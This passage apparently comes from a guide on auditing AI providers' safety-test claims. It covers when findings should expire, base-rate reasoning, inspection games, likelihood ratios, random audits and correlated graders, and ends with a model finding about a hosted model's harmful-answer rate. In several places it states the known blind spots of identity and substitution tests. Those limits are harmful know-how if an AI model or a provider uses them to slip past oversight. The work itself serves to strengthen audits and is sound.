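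Brundage and colleagues' rule that a finding lapses after a material change should cover changes to the system prompt and sampling settings as well as the weights and filters. It should apply whether the provider announces the change or the auditor detects it. Even updates that seem unrelated to safety can affect it. When Richter and colleagues trained Llama 3 on several sets of ordinary language tasks, one of the models became more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. After a change, the auditor can first repeat a short version of the safety test and keep the old finding only if the result rules out a difference large enough to matter.

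Findings also need an expiry date, because an auditor won't notice every change. Chauvin and colleagues recorded 0.86 alarms per endpoint per year. If changes occur at random at that rate, an endpoint has about a 19% chance of changing within three months and a 35% chance within six. Rates differed widely between providers. Fireworks had 2.2 alarms per endpoint-year, while OpenAI had none in almost seven endpoint-years. Some alarms probably reflect new hardware or software with no effect on safety, and the method can miss changes that don't affect the first token, such as a filter applied to finished answers.

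Three months is therefore a reasonable default for a service that the auditor can't monitor. The auditor could allow longer if each answer comes with an attestation that it was produced by the tested weights and configuration. A newly published jailbreak can make a favourable finding obsolete even if the service hasn't changed, since users' requests will no longer resemble the ones in the test.

An unfavourable finding should no longer apply to the current service once the provider fixes the problem and a new audit confirms the fix. It should stay on the record as a finding about the earlier version, because people relied on the provider's claim while that version was in use.

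## Weighing a result when the share of false claims is unknown

Suppose auditors test 1,000 claims with a method that flags 80% of false claims and 5% of true ones. If 100 of the claims are false, the auditors flag 80 false claims and 45 true ones, so 64% of the flagged claims are false. If only 10 are false, they flag 8 false claims and about 50 true ones, so 14% of the flagged claims are false.

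Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and a the false-accusation rate, then

P(false | flagged) = bd / [bd + (1 − b)a].

For a claim that passes the test, the formula is

P(false | passed) = b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − a)].

| Base rate | Chance that a flagged claim is false | Chance that a passed claim is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% |
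| 10% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 94% | 17% |

The chance that a flagged provider is honest depends on the share of false claims. It is 86% if 1% of claims are false, and 6% if 50% are. Reading the 5% as this chance is a mistake known as the prosecutor's fallacy. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) makes the same point about software that detects AI-written essays. If a detector is right about 95% of both human and AI essays, a flagged essay has a 16% chance of being AI-written when 1% of essays are, and a 95% chance when half are.

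The interpretation of a pass also depends on the share of claims that are false. If 1% are false, a pass raises the chance that a claim is true from 99% to 99.8%, so the audit adds very little. If half are false, a pass raises it from 50% to 83%, and about one in six claims that pass is still false.

### Why nobody knows the base rate

To measure the share of false claims, someone would have to fully check many testing claims, and few people have been able to. Chaudhury found that outsiders could directly verify only 13 of 61 public claims. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that OpenAI's framework didn't explicitly commit the company to having outsiders replicate its evaluations, except in deeper assessments requested by its own safety advisory group. OpenAI may have changed its practice since.

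Disagreements between published results can't be used to estimate the share of false claims. *Evaluation Cards* found many disagreements, but it applies the same 5% threshold to every test and ignores sampling error, so some could be due to chance. A disagreement also doesn't show which organisation was wrong.

The services that auditors have examined are not a random sample either. *Real Money, Fake Models* identified 17 shadow APIs and ran identity checks on three, chosen for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. Of the 24 endpoints it tested, 11 failed. The paper does not extend this result to the other 14 services. There is even less reason to apply it to the large AI companies, since individuals who don't clearly identify themselves run 15 of the 17 services. This failure rate, like those from the other identity audits, does not measure how often developers make false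 claims about safety tests.

Selection can bias the share of false claims in either direction. Auditors who investigate complaints will find a higher share than there is in general, and auditors who examine only volunteers will probably find a lower one.

### Providers respond to audits

Even a correctly measured base rate of false claims could soon be out of date, because providers consider the chance of being caught when deciding whether to make one. Game theorists study this with inspection games, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check.

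Suppose a false claim would earn a provider an extra $600,000, and an adverse audit finding would cost it $4 million. If the auditor examines a share q of all claims, an honest provider has a 0.05q chance of an adverse finding and a dishonest one has a 0.80q chance. Lying therefore adds 0.75q × $4 million to the provider's expected losses. This equals the $600,000 gain when q is 20%.

The auditor also has to decide whether auditing is worthwhile. Suppose an audit costs $100,000, catching a false claim is worth $2 million to the public, and a false accusation does $2 million of harm. If a share s of claims are false, the net value of an audit in millions of dollars is

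0.80s × 2 − 0.05(1 − s) × 2 − 0.1,

which is zero when s is about 12%. If fewer claims are false, the auditor does better by not auditing, and then lying pays. If more are false, the auditor does best by auditing every claim, and then lying doesn't pay. The only equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, has 20% of claims audited and 12% of them false.

Suppose the government doubles the penalty to $8 million. The provider's gains and losses then balance at an audit rate of 10%, but the share of false claims stays at 12%, because the penalty doesn't appear in the auditor's calculation. If audits instead become half as expensive, the share of false claims falls to about 9%. These results are surprising if we make the mistake that Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, calls the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, which is to treat the behavior of someone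 who responds to us as a fixed probability. Someone deciding whether to stay in can treat the chance of rain as fixed, but a driver deciding whether to speed faces police who respond to drivers. An auditor who treats last year's share of false claims as fixed for this year makes the same mistake.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, derive the same kind of equilibrium for use in training one AI model to check another's answers. They show that the players don't generally settle into it. If that also holds for providers and auditors, the base rate could keep rising and falling as each side reacts to the other. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) argues that the odd result about penalties goes away when the number of players is finite, which is relevant here because only a few companies build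 the most advanced models.

Auditors can also choose how intensively to test. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits of whether a company has removed people's data from an AI model. In these modeled audits, more intensive testing raises both the chance of detection and the auditor's costs, and the company takes this into account when deciding how thoroughly to comply.

An auditor can avoid the equilibrium by announcing an audit rate and sticking to it, which Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call leadership. In the example, a binding promise to audit 21% of claims makes lying unprofitable, so no provider lies. A higher penalty is then useful because it lets the auditor promise fewer audits. But a policy that deters lying also makes each flag weaker evidence that a particular provider lied. If no claims were false, every flag would be a false accusation,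 though in practice some claims would still be false by mistake.

### Reporting the likelihood ratio

An auditor can avoid choosing a prior (the probability that the claim is false before seeing the test result) by reporting only the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the number by which the result multiplies the odds that the claim is false. It is 0.80/0.05, or 16, for a flag and 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, for a pass. With a prior of 10%, the odds that the claim is false are 1 to 9, and a flag raises them to 16 to 9, a probability of 64%. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) describes the same approach in court, where a forensic expert supplies the likelihood ratio and the judge or jury supplies the prior.

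This keeps the auditor from presenting a guess about other providers as a finding about this one. But readers may not know how to use a ratio. They could take "16 times as probable" to mean that the odds are 16 to 1 that the provider lied, which is the prosecutor's fallacy again. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* notes that there is less agreement on how experts should present the ratio than on the rule itself.

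The ratio also depends on what the auditor means by a false claim. Suppose a provider claims a harmful-answer rate of 1%, and a re-run gives 22 harmful answers in 1,000. That count is about 200 times as probable at a true rate of 2% as at 1%, but only about 53 times as probable at 1.5%. If the alternative is 5%, the result is evidence for the provider's claim. The count is about 140 times as probable at 1% as at 5%, because a model with a 5% rate would usually give around 50 harmful answers. An auditor who reports a ratio therefore has to state both rates.

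A test's likelihood ratio depends on the model and the prompts. When a provider diverted 10% of requests to another model, *API-TAIL* detected it with 200 queries between 33% and 100% of the time. If the false-accusation rate is 6.9%, the highest it measured on any honest service, a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 5 at the lowest detection rate and 14 at the highest. At the lowest rate, a pass would lower a 10% prior probability that the claim is false only to about 7%.

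A perfect record in a small study can't support a very large ratio either. *KBF* (2026), an identity test based on the limits of each model's knowledge, flagged all 155 substitutions it was meant to catch and none of 16 honest services. With no false accusations in 16 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 17% (at 95% confidence), which gives a ratio of only about 6. A later round had no false accusations in 28 more honest trials, and pooling the two rounds raises the supported ratio to about 15.

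Honest services that differ from those in the study can be falsely accused much more often. Schnell cites a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors of AI-written text wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays by people writing in a second language. At that rate, even a detector that caught every AI-written essay would be only 1.6 times as likely to flag an AI-written essay as one of these.

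### Showing a range of priors

An auditor can show the conclusion for several priors, as in the table at the start of this section, instead of leaving the prior out. This shows readers how much the conclusion depends on an assumption nobody can check. But a range from 14% to 94% doesn't help a regulator who has to make a decision, and each side can quote the row it prefers. Whoever picks the rows also influences the result, since a table that stopped at 10% would make the provider look better.

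A more useful figure is the lowest prior at which the evidence would justify a decision. For a single flag with a likelihood ratio of 16, the claim is more likely false than true if the prior is above 1/17, or about 6%. If a false accusation does ten times as much harm as a false clearance, the auditor should be about 91% sure the claim is false before accusing the provider, which requires a prior of about 38%. A regulator who can't estimate the prior may still be able to judge whether it is above 6%. If nobody can justify even that judgment, one flag isn't enough to accuse the provider.

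### Estimating the share from random audits

A regulator with the power to choose whom to audit can estimate the base rate directly. It draws claims at random, tests them all and corrects the flagged share for the test's errors. If p is the flagged share, then

p = bd + (1 − b)a, so b = (p − a) / (d − a).

This is the correction for grader errors described earlier, applied to claims instead of answers. It comes from epidemiology, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If the test flags 12% of claims, the estimated share of false claims is 0.07/0.75, or about 9%.

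The estimate is imprecise when the sample is small. If 12 of 100 claims are flagged, the 95% interval for the share of false claims runs from about 2% to 20%, even if the regulator knows the test's error rates exactly. With 120 flagged out of 1,000, it runs from about 7% to 12%. But more audits won't correct a mistake about the error rates. If the false-accusation rate is really 7% instead of 5%, the estimate falls to just under 7%. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence* (2020) shows that uncertainty about a test's error rates remains however many people are tested, and recommends putting effort into measuring those rates when a disease is rare.

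This problem arose in a coronavirus survey in Santa Clara County, California. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) reanalysed the survey's data, in which 1.5% of people tested positive and the test's measured false-positive rate was 0.5%. These rates were close enough that a true infection rate of zero remained plausible. If the regulator's test flags only 3% of claims, the correction formula even gives an impossible answer, that −2.7% of claims are false. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that this happens whenever the flagged share is below the false-positive rate, and recommends Bayesian methods to handle the uncertainty better.

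*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that correcting an estimate for a test's assumed error rates magnifies any mistakes in those rates when the test separates true from false poorly. Suppose 10% of claims are false and the regulator believes the false-accusation rate is 5% when it is 7%. The regulator will estimate that about 12% of claims are false if the test's detection rate is 80%, but about 16% if it is 33%. The paper also warns against using one set of error rates to compare two groups. If resellers use more varied settings than developers and therefore trigger more false flags, the regulator could conclude that resellers lie more often even if they don't.

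Random audits also count only the false claims that the test can detect. An identity test won't reveal that a provider published the best of ten runs, so the estimated share leaves out such claims. Despite these problems, random audits are the only method here that can replace a guessed prior with a measured one. The regulator needs to repeat them as providers adjust.

### Using a flag to start a deeper check

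The last approach is to treat a flag only as a reason to look further. Suppose 10 of 1,000 claims are false and the first test flags 8 of them plus about 50 true ones. The auditor checks the flagged claims with a slower method that catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 1% of true ones. If the two methods' errors are independent, about 7 false claims and 0.5 true ones fail both on average, so a claim that fails both has a 94% chance of being false. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence* makes the same point about medicine, where an independent second test would remove almost all false positives.

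Running a deeper check on providers that fail the first test is the best default for most auditors because it gives a usable answer even when false claims are rare. But it misses the two false claims that passed the first test, and about 50 honest providers have to answer questions and hand over records. If news of the deeper check leaks, it may do them some of the harm an accusation would. A provider may also refuse the deeper check unless the auditor has an enforceable legal power to require it.

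Auditors and regulators can combine these approaches. An auditor can start with a cheap test, investigate whatever it flags, and report the likelihood ratio of the full evidence and the prior needed to justify acting on it. A regulator can reserve part of its budget for random audits.

### The predictive value of a pass

System cards contain many claims, and an auditor usually has time to check only a few. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, model a similar problem in AI-written documents. A document contains n claims. It is either reliable, with no false claims, or unreliable, with f false ones. A reviewer checks b of the claims at random, and the document passes if all b are true. An unreliable document then passes with probability

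q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b),

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. If p is the prior probability that the document is reliable, the predictive value of a pass is

PVP = p / [p + (1 − p)q].

If two of the 40 testing claims in a system card are false, an auditor who checks five claims will miss both false ones about 76% of the time. If the auditor initially gave the card a 50% chance of being reliable, finding no false claims among those five raises that chance only to about 57%.

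Adding true claims to a document makes a pass easier to get and less informative. Bańka and Chudziak increased the length of their documents from 10 claims to 80 while keeping two false claims in each unreliable document and checking five claims. The share of unreliable documents that passed rose from 22% to 88%, and the predictive value of a pass fell from 82% to 53%. A provider could exploit this by filling its card with minor results that are easy to get right. When the number of false claims grew with the document, staying at a fifth of the claims in unreliable documents, the predictive value fell only from 82% to 76%.

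With the same prior and two false claims, keeping the predictive value at 80% or more requires the reviewer to check 5 claims if the document makes 10, and 40 if it makes 80. Keeping it at 90% or more requires checking 7 and 53 claims, respectively. The level a reader should require depends on the stakes. If accepting an unreliable document causes a loss L and accepting a reliable one brings a benefit V, the reader should accept only if the predictive value is at least L/(V + L). This threshold is 80% when the loss is four times the benefit.

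Bańka and Chudziak built their documents from fact-checking data with known answers, so their reviewer never made a mistake, but an auditor of safety tests will make some. If each check has the 5% and 80% rates used above, the predictive value in the 40-claim example falls from 57% to about 55%, and about 23% of entirely true cards fail at least one of the five checks. Bańka and Chudziak's model also treats every claim as equally important. An auditor with five checks should use some of them on the results that matter most for safety, such as those on weapons, and report a pass as covering only the claims checked.

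### Combining evidence that shares a cause

Two flags from independent tests are much stronger evidence than one because their likelihood ratios multiply. If each flag has a ratio of 16, the combined ratio is 256. A prior of 1% then rises to 256/(256 + 99), or 72%, compared with 14% after one flag.

We can multiply the ratios only if the two tests' results are independent once we know whether the claim is true. Suppose both tests use the same grader, and half the honest providers that fail the first test also fail the second. Then 2.5% of honest providers fail both tests, instead of 0.25%. If the tests still detect false claims independently, the combined ratio is 0.64/0.025, or about 26, and the probability that the claim is false rises from 1% to only about 21%. The same problem arises if the tests share prompts that are unusual in some harmless way, or a reference copy with a wrong setting.

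Using several AI graders often helps less than it appears to, because they tend to make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found 51 items that all nine of its graders got wrong, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the formula for groups of similar requests gives a factor of about 4.1, and the nine were worth only about 2.2 independent graders. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to label products for online shops, found that 21 grader configurations were worth about 2.6 independent graders. The average correlation was 0.53 for graders from one model family and 0.34 for graders from different families, so mixing families helped but did not make the errors independent. An auditor shouldn't use 2.2 or 2.6 as the exponent for a likelihood ratio, because these numbers describe the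 precision of an average, not how often every grader wrongly flags the same honest provider.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, borrow a better model from reliability engineering. In it, some errors have a shared cause that affects every reviewer at once, and the rest are independent. If γ is the chance of a shared miss and r is each reviewer's chance of missing a fault otherwise, the chance that k reviewers all miss it is

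γ + (1 − γ)rᵏ.

Adding reviewers makes the second term vanish but leaves γ unchanged. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that if each reviewer misses 10% of faults and nine reviewers are about as effective as two independent ones, γ could be as high as 4.6%. Two independent reviewers would both miss a fault only 1% of the time, so one reviewer of a truly different kind could be more useful than any number of similar ones. They caution that 4.6% is an upper limit based on graders, which may not behave like auditors.

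The same reasoning limits the strength of repeated flags. If a shared fault causes every test to flag 2% of honest providers, the combined ratio can never exceed 1/0.02, or 50, however many tests the auditor runs, so a prior of 1% can never rise above about 34%. The auditor would learn more by having people read the flagged answers, or by comparing the provider's records with a cloud company's bills, than by running another test with the same grader. Before combining results, the auditor should list the prompts, graders, software and references that each test used, and multiply ratios only for tests that share nothing important.

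### Wording the finding

Suppose the hypothetical provider's records are in order, the hosted model passes an identity test, and the auditor's re-run gives 22 harmful answers in 1,000 instead of 10. The first two results don't offset the third, because neither shows that the model's true rate of harmful answers is at most 1%. The records support the provider's claim that it ran the test and counted 10 harmful answers. The identity test makes it less likely that the provider swapped in a very different model, though it could have missed a small change.

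If the requests are independent and the grading is correct, the re-run favours a true rate of 2% over 1% by about 200 to 1, which would raise a prior of 10% to 96%. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that the auditor's grader wrongly flags 1.2% of harmless answers, the ratio falls to about 8 to 1, because a model with a true rate of 1% would often produce about 22 flags with such a grader. The same prior then rises only to 47%. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), an essay on false positives in science, makes the general point that a result carries little weight if it would also be common without the thing it is supposed to show.

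Before publishing, the auditor should therefore have people read the flagged answers. If they confirm that all 22 are harmful, the faulty grader no longer explains the count and the ratio returns to about 200. If they find that 12 are harmless, the discrepancy disappears.

A single verdict on the whole claim would hide these differences. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which proposes a protocol for auditing AI research agents, uses four verdicts: pass, refuted, inconclusive and not evaluated. It also labels an inconclusive result as due either to an incomplete audit or to statistical uncertainty. With people confirming the 22 answers, the auditor could use the scale like this:

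| Part of the claim | Evidence | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The provider ran the test and counted 10 harmful answers | Transcripts, compute logs and earlier hashes agree | Pass |
| The hosted model is the tested checkpoint | Identity test found no difference | Pass, for differences the test can detect |
| The true rate is at most 1% | 22 confirmed harmful answers in 1,000 | Refuted, for these requests on this date |
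| The provider reported every run | The auditor had no log of all runs | Not evaluated |

Until people have read the 22 answers, the third verdict should be "inconclusive, audit incomplete".

An auditor's wording needs as much care as the verdict. *Real Money, Fake Models* says that a fingerprint match "supports but does not prove" which model a service runs. It uses the term "deceptive model claim" only where a service is sold under one model's name and its answers match another's, and says the term doesn't establish intent. Many readers will still take "deceptive" to mean deliberate, so an auditor would do better to describe the mismatch.

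Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish their detection and false-accusation rates together, because a test can catch every false claim by flagging everything. They also want each important record to show whether the observation was complete, which population it came from and what the auditor excluded. For example, if software cuts off the end of an answer before hashing the transcript, the hash can prove only that nobody altered the shortened version.

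The finding could read:

> On 3 March, the hosted model gave 22 harmful answers to 1,000 new requests of the kind the provider describes, with no system prompt and no filters. Two people read all 22 and agreed they were harmful. All 1,000 answers arrived complete, and we excluded none. If the requests are independent, a model with a true rate of 1% would give 22 or more harmful answers in about 0.07% of such tests. This is strong evidence that the model's rate on these requests is above the 1% the provider claims. The provider's records support its statement that it counted 10 harmful answers in its test. We found no difference between the hosted model and the tested checkpoint, but our identity test can miss small changes. We did not see a log of all the provider's runs. We do not know why the two results differ, and we have no evidence that the provider intended to mislead anyone. This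 finding expires on 3 June, or earlier if the model or its configuration changes materially.

The auditor should report the finding with the error rates of both tests, the likelihood ratio, and the two rates that the ratio compares. The finding should not say that the auditor is "99.93% certain" that the claim is false. That would be the prosecutor's fallacy, because it treats 0.07%, the chance of this result if the claim were true, as the chance that the claim is true. The finding should also include any explanation the provider offers and state which parts of it the auditor checked.
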